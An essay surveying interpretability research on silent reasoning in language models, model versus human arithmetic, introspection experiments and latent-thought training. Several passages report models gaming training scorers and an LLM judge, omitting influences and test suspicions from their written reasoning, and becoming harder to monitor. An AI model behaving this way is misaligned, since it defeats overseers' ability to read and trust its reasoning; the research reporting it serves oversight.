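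Gurnee and colleagues tested the connection between what a model could say and how it reasons silently. They took transcripts of Haiku 4.5 at work, interrupted each with a question that invited reflection, and trained the model only on a suitable ethical answer. They never asked for reflection during testing, but the model's average dishonesty score in a test about fabricated software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" also became more common in the lens. Deleting 176 directions for such words raised the score back to 0.22, but made no difference to the model without this training.

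On a second test, which involved hidden instructions to deceive users, training reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and deleting similar words raised it only to 0.23. Some of the improvement must therefore have come from changes that the deleted words didn't capture. Even so, both tests suggest that training a model to say something in one situation can change how it processes another situation where it doesn't say it.

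### What the critics dispute

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the research. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) focused mostly on the research's comparison to the human brain. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory. According to this theory, the brain runs many specialized processes in parallel without awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them.

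Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery of the J-space a landmark in consciousness research, but list several differences between the model and the brain. One is that information in the brain circulates in loops that can sustain a thought, while a transformer passes information through its layers once for each token. They acknowledge that successive layers could play a similar role to these loops, as seems to happen in step-by-step arithmetic, and that each token the model writes becomes input for the next.

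Dehaene and Naccache also thought that 25 active concepts was a lot compared with the three or four that people can usually hold in mind. The researchers partly answered this with the word-list experiments, which they added after the first draft of the commentary. Dehaene and Naccache also asked whether concepts enter the J-space suddenly, as stimuli enter awareness in people. In another added experiment, the researchers gave the model blends of two country names. Early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the network, the activations settled close to one country or the other.

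Two further tests grew out of these exchanges and bear more directly on reasoning. In one, a passage mentioned croissants and the Louvre, and the model had to name a country other than the one implied. Deleting "France" from the early part of the J-space made the model wrongly name France about five times as often, but hardly affected its ability to name France when asked to. The model apparently has to represent the obvious answer in order to avoid it, which is a different kind of unspoken step from the one in the spider example.

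In the other test, the first word of a sequence determined the last, with a varying number of distracting words in between. For example, if "violin" came first, "river" came last. In preliminary results, removing the J-space contents made the model's predictions worse when the gap was long, but not when the two words were next to each other.

In a second commentary, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, who study possible consciousness in AI, question whether the J-space is a workspace. In the traditional theory, a workspace connects separate modules that each do a sophisticated job. Butlin and colleagues note that the research gives no evidence that Claude has such modules, and that broadly influencing later computation is not the same as broadcasting to every module. They still consider the findings strong evidence against the view that language models are stochastic parrots that only repeat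 learned associations.

These objections matter more for claims about consciousness than for the claim that models carry out reasoning steps they don't write down. If Claude computes "spider" without writing it and uses it to count legs, it has taken such a step, whether or not the part of the model where this happens resembles a human workspace.

### Limitations and replications

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge limitations that affect the computation claim more directly. They can't predict which tasks will use the J-space, so "automatic" is partly a label they attach after seeing the result. They don't know how a concept gets into the J-space, and they can't interpret some lens readings. They also can't tell whether the early layers really contain no verbalizable concepts or the lens fails to read them.

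Most of the experiments used Anthropic's models, whose weights are not public. But a third commentary includes an independent replication of some of the findings on a model with public weights. Its author, Neel Nanda, leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. The earlier success on Qwen 3.6 27B and failure on GPT-2 could mean that only larger models develop this kind of unspoken reasoning, or just that the lens works worse on small models.

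Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a later version of the lens that revealed intermediates more reliably than the original in their tests. They explain that some positions in the texts used to build the original lens contribute very noisy derivatives, which corrupt the average. Their version groups similar activations, calculates a separate average for each group and learns how much weight to give each one. The learned weights mostly discard the groups that give poor readings. They present the result as preliminary and have released the method with a demonstration on Qwen 3.6 27B.

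### How much can current models do without writing?

In 2023, Sutskever described models as bad at multi-step reasoning when they don't write out the steps. By late 2026, they had improved considerably. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without reasoning in writing. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

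Anthropic's finding concerns problems that a model can solve with no written reasoning, while OpenAI's concerns how well someone reading a model's written reasoning can detect what the model is doing. Written reasoning could become less revealing because the model carries out more steps silently, but also because it writes more tersely or leaves out its motives. Lindsey treats both findings as reasons to worry that models now do more of their thinking without putting it into words, and to develop methods that monitor activations directly.

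A newer model might do better on problems of this kind because it chains more steps together silently, or because it has learned shortcuts that reduce the number of steps it needs. The swaps on Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 can't show which explanation applies to Mythos 5.2. Silent reasoning still has limits, as Filbry and colleagues found with models from 2026.

### Whose reasoning is it?

The experiments support the computation claim, but none compares the model's steps with a person's. Someone who writes that the animal that spins webs has eight legs probably thought of a spider, but they may have copied the sentence from a quiz book. The researchers showed that Claude computes "spider", which helps it predict "8" in either case.

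Any system that works through (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in steps is likely to get 21, then 42, then 49, because the brackets and the rules of arithmetic leave almost no choice of order. A person would probably get the same numbers, so this example seems to offer a closer match, but the match isn't evidence of how a writer thinks. Rhyming lines can be planned in more than one order. Claude had "fight" in its J-space before it wrote the second line, whereas a poet might have started with "the coming fight" and then searched for a first line to go with it.

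Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-space already exists after training on next-token prediction alone, before any training as an assistant. Anthropic describes an example in which a user mentions a dangerous dose of medication without seeming to realize the danger. While the model trained only on prediction read this message, its J-space seemed to contain information about the user who wrote it. "WARNING" and "dangerous" appeared there only once the model began to write its reply. In the finished assistant, those words appeared while it was still reading the message.

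The argument from prediction would lead us to expect this finding, since representing the writer helps a model predict text. The finding suggests that models can use the same verbalizable format for facts about a writer and for steps in their own reasoning. But a fact about a user is a state, like the beliefs and emotions in the previous section, not a step in the user's thinking.

A direct test would need a writer whose steps differ from the ones the model would take by itself. Tom, the pupil who finds the correct sum and then subtracts the carried ten, would be a good subject. Suppose a transcript includes his remark "forty-two, take away ten", and the teacher then asks him for 38 + 14. Tom would silently get 52, subtract ten and answer 42. Maya would also answer 42, but without thinking of 52, because she never carries.

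If a model had inferred Tom's procedure, 52 should appear in its activations before 42, and replacing 52 with 53 should change the predicted answer to 43. Finding 52 alone would not show that the model had inferred the procedure, because it might work out the correct sum no matter who was answering. The swap should change the prediction for Tom but not for Maya.

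## Is the model's process the same as the one behind human text?

The same-process claim is that the steps inside a model match those that produced the human text. Addition is a good test because schools teach a standard method and researchers have traced how several models add. To add 36 and 59 by the school method, a person adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes the 5, carries the 1, then adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9 tens. Claude 3.5 Haiku also answers 95, but Lindsey and colleagues found that it uses a different method.

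### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The researchers gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded the activity of its features at the equals sign. Some features responded to numbers of roughly a certain size, and others to last digits. An attribution graph for 36 + 59 then revealed two paths that run in parallel:

- On the rough path, a feature for adding something near 57 feeds into one for adding something near 36 to something near 60. That leads to a feature for a sum near 92.
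- On the exact path, a feature for adding a number that ends in 9 feeds into one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. That leads to a feature for a sum that ends in 5.

The model combines the two results, and 95 is the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

Part of this resembles what people do, since many people have also memorized that 6 + 9 is 15. But the graph contains no carried 1, which is what makes the answer 95 rather than 85 in the school method. Claude instead gets 95 because its rough estimate, 92, is closer to 95 than to 85, and this works as long as the estimate is within five of the true sum.

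A system that adds this way should also make some different mistakes from a pupil who carries digits. If its estimate for 36 + 59 were 88, it would answer 85, as would a pupil who forgot to carry. But a poor estimate for 31 + 25 could produce 46 or 66, which forgetting to carry can't explain because there is nothing to carry. Errors on sums without a carry would therefore help to tell the two methods apart.

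When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the school method, including the carried 1. They traced its answer again in that conversation and found the same features as before, so it had not switched to that method. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add by a separate process; nothing in that training required its description to match how it adds.

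The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in texts where nobody seemed to be adding. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Claude predicted the year of publication by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers swapped in a feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Whoever wrote the citation almost certainly copied the year from the article rather than calculating it, so this is a clear counterexample to the claim that the model uses the same process as the writer.

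### Other accounts of arithmetic

Nikankin and colleagues, however, concluded in 2024 that arithmetic in other models relies on "bags of heuristics", as Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* These are many small rules that each favour certain answers. One might favour answers in the nineties, for example, and another answers that end in 5.

According to IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, another team found that three models represent numbers as points on a helix. In simplified form, the helix is like a spiral staircase with ten steps to each turn. A number's height gives its size, and its angle gives its last digit. Numbers ending in 6 are six-tenths of the way round, and numbers ending in 9 are nine-tenths. Adding these two rotations gives one and a half turns, which ends at the angle for 5. The method isn't always accurate in practice,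 and one of the models, GPT-J, got only 80.5% of two-digit sums right.

These accounts may partly describe the same thing. A rule that favours sums ending in 5 could respond to one angle on the helix, and Claude's rough path would correspond to height on the helix and its exact path to angle. None of the three accounts describes a model adding column by column from right to left.

A model that had never seen human text came closer to the school method in one way. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer only to add whole numbers. It handled each digit of the answer separately, as the school method does, but it worked on the digits in parallel and used different procedures for different positions. The model can't have learned to handle digits separately by reading people's explanations, so a resemblance to a human method can come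 from the task itself.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

Unlike human addition, a simulated orbit comes from a process we know exactly. Vafa and colleagues used Newton's laws to simulate planets moving around a sun, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of the planets' positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

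They then tested whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network predicted orbits by calculating forces, a little further training should be enough to make it output them. The researchers fine-tuned it on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions of the rest were poor.

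They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems. Software then searched for the formula that best described the model's predictions in each of five samples, and found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same software recovered Newton's law every time.

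In a broader test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on 100 small datasets, each based on a simple function of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and its predictions often differed when the states were similar. They conclude that it had learned piecemeal heuristics instead of a single law.

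They found something similar with the board game Othello. Networks that predicted legal moves well often got the board wrong when fine-tuned to output it, but the wrong board usually allowed the same legal moves as the right one. We would expect this if training rewards a network only for distinctions that improve its predictions.

### Was the test fair?

Fine-tuning changes a network, so it may destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the orbit experiment and found that, during fine-tuning, the deeper layers lost information about changing quantities such as speed and distance, and the network came to rely on constants such as mass. When the researchers instead used linear probes on the unchanged network, they recovered the inverse-square relation between force and distance.

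In the experiments with orbits and fluids, probes on unchanged networks reached correlations above 0.90 with the true physical quantities, while fine-tuning could reduce the correlation to about 0.05. Fine-tuning could also make a network look better than it was. In a simulated supernova, the fine-tuned network estimated energy fairly accurately even though the original network had failed to predict the explosion.

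This reply weakens the conclusion that the network contained nothing resembling Newton's law. But a probe shows only that the information is present. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network would use that information when learning a related task, and it didn't.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found a more basic problem in how Vafa and colleagues had represented positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token. The vectors for these tokens started out random, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it couldn't calculate accurate forces.

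Liu and colleagues therefore trained new networks on the coordinates themselves. They also added noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the networks learned to cope with their own small errors. These networks predicted orbits well, but what they represented depended on how many earlier positions they could see:

| Positions visible to the network | How well probes recovered the force (R²) | How well probes recovered the shape of the orbit (R²) |
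|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network given 100 positions seems to have fitted an ellipse to the planet's path and continued the curve, much as the astronomer Johannes Kepler described orbits before Newton explained them. The network given only two seems to have calculated the force and used it to work out the next position. The evidence comes from probes, so it doesn't establish that either network used these quantities.

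Newton's laws generated the data step by step. The network that had access to only two positions most resembled this process, but it predicted less accurately than the network that fit an ellipse, because fitting an ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Language models can usually use thousands of earlier tokens, so they too may often predict best with a method that the writer didn't use. The ellipse is still a real hidden property of the orbit, so a network can learn hidden variables correctly without copying the process that generated the data.

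### Why written reasoning is weak evidence

Comparing the working that people and models write down is not enough to tell whether they use the same process, because people's written reasoning is a report for a reader, not a recording of their thoughts. A mathematician who publishes a proof usually leaves out the failed attempts. A pupil adding 36 and 59 may work out 36 + 60 and take away 1, but write "carry the 1" because the teacher expects it.

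People can also be wrong about their own reasons. In a study that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair furthest to the right. When asked why, none mentioned its position. Jack Lindsey, who led the work on addition in Claude, told Scientific American that "maybe humans don't really know how they do math in their heads either".

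A model trained on text learns from these reports. Claude's explanation that it carries digits is a good prediction of what a person would write, but it is wrong about how Claude does the arithmetic and might be wrong about how the person does it too. A match between a model's explanation and a human one is therefore very weak evidence that the processes behind them match.

Models' written reasoning also leaves out things that influenced their answers. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, published by Anthropic researchers in April 2025, measured how often this happens. The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. In a separate experiment,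 models learned to exploit flaws in how their training scored them. They did so in more than 99% of cases, but in most settings their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

The problem seems to have persisted into 2026, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested in some tests but never wrote that it did. This finding doesn't update the 25% figure, because it doesn't measure how often the model leaves out something that changed its answer.

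Written steps can even come in the opposite order from the process that produced them. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a post about the research on Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes a maths problem where Claude first settled on the number the calculation should reach, then found steps that led to it. People also work backwards when they already know the answer they want. The shoppers didn't mention what had influenced them either, so a model's omissions are hardly evidence that it reasons differently from people.

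Written reasoning is better evidence of the underlying process when the writer needs it to reach the answer. Most people can't multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, so their working on paper is a fairly complete record of the main steps. A model that needs to write down the same partial results to get the answer is following the same procedure in an important sense, even if it does each small multiplication differently. The claim that the model and the human use the same process is most plausible in cases like this, but the steps they share are ones that people write down rather than hidden ones.

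### Can models report their own internal states?

If models could observe their own processing, researchers could ask them about it instead of tracing circuits. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) describes attempts to test this ability, which began with Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). Lindsey told Claude that he might inject a "thought" into its activations and asked whether it detected one.

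Lindsey injected a thought into Claude by steering it with a vector for text in capitals. Claude reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept.

Adding a vector for "bread" makes a model more likely to say "bread" whatever the question is, so naming the concept is not enough to show introspection. Lindsey therefore asked the model first whether there was an injected thought. To answer yes, the model needs some sign that its processing is unusual, not just a greater tendency to say a particular word.

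In another experiment, he put the word "bread" into Claude's reply where it made no sense. When asked about it, Claude called the word an accident. But when he also injected "bread" into Claude's activations from before the reply, Claude accepted the word as intentional. So its answer depended on its earlier internal state as well as the text.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the detection test on two large open models with 821 concepts. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller model, which almost always denied that anything had been injected unless the prompt explained how introspection in AI might work.

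| Study | Model | Detected the injection | Named the right concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | About 20% did both, at the best layer and strength | About 20% did both | 0 in 100 trials |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | 54% at the best layer | 14% at the best layer | 0 in 30 trials |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | 32% at the best layer | 13% at the best layer | 0 in 50 trials |
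| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen 32B | 0.3%, or 39.9% with the explanation | Measured differently | Rose by 0.6 percentage points with the explanation |

The false-alarm figures make these results look stronger than they are, because those figures come from trials without an injection, and an injection can also make a model say yes to other questions. At one setting, Lederman and Mahowald found that Qwen3-235B claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands, and agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the layers they considered most reliable, the model said yes to the question about injected thoughts more often than to any of the other questions, so they still conclude that it detected something.

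The models don't seem to have detected the injected concept itself. About three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then make up the content, and they compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their own behavior.

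Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results give more support to the idea that models can detect content. When the prompt included the explanation, the model's choices among nine concepts carried 1.05 bits of information about which one had been injected, up from 0.61. Identifying the concept perfectly would take about 3.2 bits. But according to *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, a post about the same research, incorrect explanations and vague, poetic talk of resonance and echoes had similar effects on the model's tendency to report an injection.

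Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a convincing test of introspection must be impossible to pass using only the model's input, and must require the model to represent its own representations, not just use them. They found that models could not reliably distinguish tampering with their activations from unusual changes to their input text, which suggests a general ability to detect anomalies. In another kind of test, where models predict labels derived from their own activations, simple classifiers that saw only the input did equally well.

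The most recent review, Shiller's *LLM Introspection* (December 4, 2026), is also sceptical. Shiller repeated the injection experiments on a wide range of models and calls the results "fairly messy". He finds that other explanations can account for much of what looks like introspection in open models, and he thinks researchers at the leading companies now have to show that their own models are different.

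Even a model that passed these tests perfectly would only have reported that a concept was present. Claude 3.5 Haiku failed to describe how it added 36 and 59, which would require access to a sequence of steps. Anthropic's later research suggests that Claude can report what is in its J-space much better than what is outside it. The features for rough size and last digit may lie outside it, which could explain the failure, but this is a guess.

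### How closely do two processes have to match?

Someone who defends the same-process claim can reply that it never required a match in every detail. Two people who add by the school method are using the same process even though no two brains are wired alike. The question is which level of description matters, and for 36 + 59 the answer changes from one level to the next:

| Level | What has to match | Claude 3.5 Haiku and the school method |
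|---|---|---|
| Answers | The final result | Both give 95 |
| Intermediate results | The same partial results, in the same order | Both find that the sum ends in 5, but only one has a carried 1 and only the other has an estimate of 92 |
| Operations | The way each result follows from earlier ones | Both rely on memory for 6 + 9, but they find the tens digit differently |
| Machinery | The physical or numerical parts that do the work | No match |

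When most people say that two people reasoned in the same way, they may mean only that their intermediate results matched. Models sometimes match people at this level, as when Claude Opus 4.5 computed 21, then 42, then 49 in the J-space. Lindsey and colleagues found another case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was completing (4 + 5) × 3. Its features for 4 + 5 pushed it towards answering 9, but other features detected that the expression had another step, so the model used the 9 to reach 27.

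I find this reply reasonable as a point about what "same" means, but it makes the claim much easier to satisfy.

Any method that respects the brackets in (4 + 5) × 3 will reach 9 before 27, so we learn little from the match about how a person thinks. Even Maya and Tom use the same process on small sums if we compare only their answers. A match is informative only if the task can be done in more than one way and the researchers choose the level of comparison before they look. There is more than one way to add 36 and 59, and Claude's intermediate results differ from those of the school method.

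The right level for comparing the two processes also depends on the purpose of the comparison. If a teacher wants a model to predict which sums a class will get wrong, the model needs to represent how pupils carry and how they forget to, but it doesn't have to carry when it does its own addition.

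## Does inferring the missing thoughts improve a model of text?

If people's thoughts leave recoverable traces in what they write, a model that first guesses the thought should predict the text better than one that predicts the words directly. For example, if a woman says her cat ran away and she still hopes it will come back, a listener might guess that she wants sympathy and expect the next speaker to offer some. Several research teams have added this step to training to see whether predictions improve.

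Let x be the conversation so far, y the next reply, and z a piece of reasoning that might lie behind the reply but doesn't appear in the text. The aim is to maximize

log p(y | x) = log Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over every possible z. This is the same weighted average as in the example of the pupil who may forget to carry, but z is now a passage that the model writes. In other words, the method treats a chain of thought as a hidden variable.

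### Why training uses a lower bound

Nobody can calculate the sum. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible thoughts of just 20 tokens. The model therefore writes a few sample thoughts, and researchers measure how likely each one makes the real reply. Training directly on the logarithm of the sum is also unstable, so they usually average the logarithms instead:

log p(y | x) ≥ average over sampled z of log p(y | x, z)

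The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so the right-hand side, averaged over all the samples the model might draw, is a lower bound. Suppose the model writes one of two thoughts with equal probability. The real reply has a probability of 0.2 after "she wants sympathy" and 0.002 after "she wants help searching". The reply's overall probability is 0.101, which has a logarithm of −2.29, but the bound is −3.91. If training raises the bound to −2, the true log-probability must be at least −2.

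The gap exists because the two thoughts lead to different predictions. If the model instead always wrote "she may want sympathy or help searching" and then gave the reply a probability of 0.101, the bound would rise to −2.29, although the overall prediction would be the same. Training on this bound can therefore favour thoughts that cover several possibilities, even when the person replying had only one in mind.

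Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) point out in *Quiet-STaR* that written thoughts give no advantage in principle to an ideal language model, because it already predicts text as well as possible. An improvement therefore shows that the original model fell short of this ideal and that writing thoughts helped, but it doesn't show why they helped.

### Early experiments on web text

Zelikman and colleagues trained Mistral 7B to generate a short thought after every token of ordinary web pages. They rewarded thoughts that made the following words more likely than other thoughts at the same position did. The thoughts improved predictions little on average, but they helped disproportionately with difficult tokens, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof. The model's accuracy also rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on school maths problems and from 36.3% to 47.2% on commonsense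 questions, without any training on the test questions.

Some of the helpful thoughts supplied missing knowledge. In a passage about making magnesium nitride, the model generated the fact that the reaction starts with magnesium, which helped it predict that the next step was to heat the metal. Other thoughts roughly approximated the next words. Before the phrase "trickiest for students", the model generated "to be the more difficult", which helps with prediction but doesn't explain why the writer considered the step tricky.

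A later method, *RLP* (2025), rewards each thought by comparing the prediction with one made without a thought:

reward = log p(next token | past, z) − log p(next token | past)

If a thought raises the probability of the right token from 10% to 30%, the reward is log 3, or about 1.1.

### Predicting the next line of a conversation

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) applied the idea to conversation. They used DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations that were written rather than recorded. The conversations have two speakers and average seven or eight turns. The researchers split 11,118 of them at every turn, which gave 76,052 examples, each pairing the conversation so far with the next reply.

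They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, in three ways:

- **Fine-tuning:** the model learned to give high probability to the real reply, without writing a thought first.
- **Thoughts as a hidden variable:** the model wrote 16 sample thoughts for each conversation. Training raised the probability of the real reply after each thought, and also made the model more likely to write the thoughts that had predicted the reply better than the others.
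- **A judge's score:** the model wrote its own reply, and another copy of Qwen scored how closely it matched the real one in meaning and information. The researchers tried this with and without thoughts.

They then measured the log-probability of real replies that weren't in the training data. Two people also compared 100 of each model's replies with the real ones, without knowing which was which, and chose the more natural and appropriate reply.

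| Training | Average log-probability of the real reply | How often people preferred the model's reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Fine-tuning | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Thoughts as a hidden variable | −1.24 | 49.75% |
| Judge's score, without thoughts | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's score, with thoughts | −10.2 | 0% |

The log-probabilities must be averages per token, since −1.24 for a whole reply would mean an implausible 29% chance of guessing it word for word. On that reading, the typical probability of the right token rose from about 18% after fine-tuning to 29% with thoughts, a large improvement. But the run with thoughts started at about −2.4, while the reported figure for the original model was −3.56. Either thoughts helped even before training, or the two figures came from different prompts or scoring. In the second case, the comparison with fine-tuning would be less exact.

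The human results are much less decisive. The difference between 47.25% and 49.75% is about five judgements out of 200, so it could easily be chance. Still, the examples suggest what thoughts might add. In a conversation between a sick child and their mother, the fine-tuned model had the mother suggest that the child go to the doctor, while the model with thoughts had her offer to call the doctor and stay at home. In the conversation about the lost cat, the fine-tuned model generated a question about where the cat had gone, which the other speaker had already addressed, while the model with thoughts generated a sympathetic reply.

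Training on the judge's score failed because the model learned to exploit the judge. It wrote long, overly polite replies that repeated reassurances, and sometimes put several alternative replies in brackets. The judge's score rose to about 1.4 out of 2 without thoughts and about 1.8 with them, while the model assigned less and less probability to the real replies. Thoughts made the model better at increasing whatever reward it was trained on, even when that made its replies less like the way people talk.

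A better judge might have reduced the problem, because the exploits worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use in training. But even its scores for style and for the intention behind a reply correlated with people's scores at only about 0.35, so the researchers left both out of the reward.

Gandhi and colleagues' results support the idea that reasoning about a conversation helps a model predict it, but they don't show that the reasoning matched anyone's thoughts. The mother is a character in a written dialogue, so her words may come from a writer imagining what a worried mother would say.

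### Filling in the reasoning behind web pages

*Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) used inferred thoughts to help a language model learn more from a limited amount of text. The paper describes web text as the compressed result of a longer thought process. GPT-4o-mini, a more capable model than the one being trained, read a passage of about eight sentences and the text before it, then wrote the background knowledge and reasoning that might have led to the passage. For a page with advice to centre data before a statistical analysis, it explained why uncentred data would distort the result.

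The researchers then continued training TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 480 million tokens of mathematical web pages together with these thoughts. They compared the result with several alternatives, all with a total budget of 8 billion training tokens. MATH consists of competition problems and GSM8K of school word problems:

| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The same 480 million tokens, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
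| 8 billion tokens of different web pages | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Paraphrases by GPT-4o-mini | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| Paraphrases with reasoning added | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Thoughts paired with their passages | 25.4% | 33.6% |
| The same thoughts mixed with unrelated passages | 22.4% | 20.2% |

Thoughts paired with 480 million tokens of text were therefore more useful than many times as much new text. But GPT-4o-mini knows far more mathematics than TinyLlama, so the thoughts may have helped simply because they contained good explanations. The unpaired thoughts in the last row are a test of this. On MATH, they preserved about 17 of the 20 percentage points gained over repeated text, so most of the benefit didn't depend on connecting each thought to the passage it explained. On GSM8K, they preserved only about 14 of 28 points. Ruan and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to the pairing, which fits the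 GSM8K result better than the MATH result.

They also tested whether TinyLlama could improve by inferring thoughts itself. After initial training on 240 million tokens with GPT-4o-mini's thoughts, it wrote four candidate thoughts for each passage of a larger collection. The researchers picked one at random, with chances proportional to

weight = p(z, passage) / q(z | passage)

Here p(z, passage) is the probability the model assigns to the thought followed by the passage, and q(z | passage) is the probability of writing that thought after seeing the passage. A thought gets a high weight if it is plausible before seeing the passage and makes the passage likely, and a lower weight if it is merely obvious after seeing the passage. The researchers trained a new model on the chosen thoughts, had it write better ones, and repeated the process.

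Using several candidate thoughts also tightens the lower bound. In the lost cat example, averaging the probabilities from two sampled thoughts before taking the logarithm raises the bound from −3.91 to −3.10. In the experiment, results improved steadily as the number of candidates increased from one to eight.

Scores on MATH rose for three rounds, and the bound on the log-probability of new text rose for four. The resulting models also beat models trained on the plain text for the same total number of tokens. This is better evidence that inferring the thoughts helps than the first experiment gave, because no stronger model supplied the explanations after the initial training. GSM8K scores fell over successive rounds when the model answered from examples in the prompt, though not after further training on such problems. The researchers used only one small model and mostly mathematical text.

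Ruan and colleagues call the thoughts generated by GPT-4o-mini a proxy for the real human ones. GPT-4o-mini could see the finished passage when it wrote them, so they resemble explanatory notes more than a record of how the author got there. For example, someone who tells readers to centre their data might have derived the rule or copied it from a textbook.

### Thoughts as vectors

A thought doesn't have to consist of words. Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Language Models with Posterior Inference of Latent Thought Vectors*, gave each text its own set of vectors, which influence the prediction of every token. The part of the model that writes the text can see only the last 256 tokens directly, so the vectors have to carry information from further away. For each text, the researchers adjusted the vectors in 16 to 64 small steps to maximize another lower bound:

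average log p(text | z) − KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z) is the distribution of vectors fitted to this text, and p(z) is a standard distribution shared by all texts. The second term penalizes this fitting, which discourages storing the whole text in the vectors.

The model appears to predict text better than much larger ones. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is, and a perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely tokens. On unseen web text, a version with 51 million parameters had a perplexity of 10.95, compared with 11.5 for the 762-million-parameter GPT-2 Large. A version with 76 million parameters reached 5.58. On Wikipedia articles, its perplexity was at most 8.0, compared with 52.5 for an ordinary transformer of the same size and 30.1 for GPT-2 Large.

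However, the ordinary models predicted each token from earlier ones, while Kong and colleagues fitted the vectors to the whole text they were scoring. The second term should correct for this. But a model with such low perplexity would normally write convincing text, and this model's unprompted writing scored worse than GPT-2 Large's, with a perplexity of 87.1 against 60.4 as measured by a larger version of GPT-2. It did better at completing a given opening, slightly outperforming GPT-2 Medium. The vectors seem to summarize a finished text well, but the evidence that they help predict upcoming text is weaker. A vector that stored the names of the people in a text would also lower perplexity, without representing anything the author intended.

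When Kong and colleagues replaced the fitting with a single network that predicted the vectors, the trained model barely used them, as happened with the strategy variable described earlier.

### Do models that reason in vectors need them?

Latent reasoning models also use vectors, but in place of written steps. After reading a question, the model feeds its final activation vector back in as the next input, without turning it into a word, and repeats this a fixed number of times before answering. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) studied two such designs, Coconut and CODI, using versions of GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B with six vectors each.

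They first cut the reasoning short and checked whether the answer changed. On two sets of logic puzzles, models that reasoned in vectors rarely needed any of them to give the same answer, while models that reasoned in words needed between 47% and 98% of their steps. This is strong evidence against earlier researchers' claim that Coconut solved these puzzles by using its vectors to search many paths at once.

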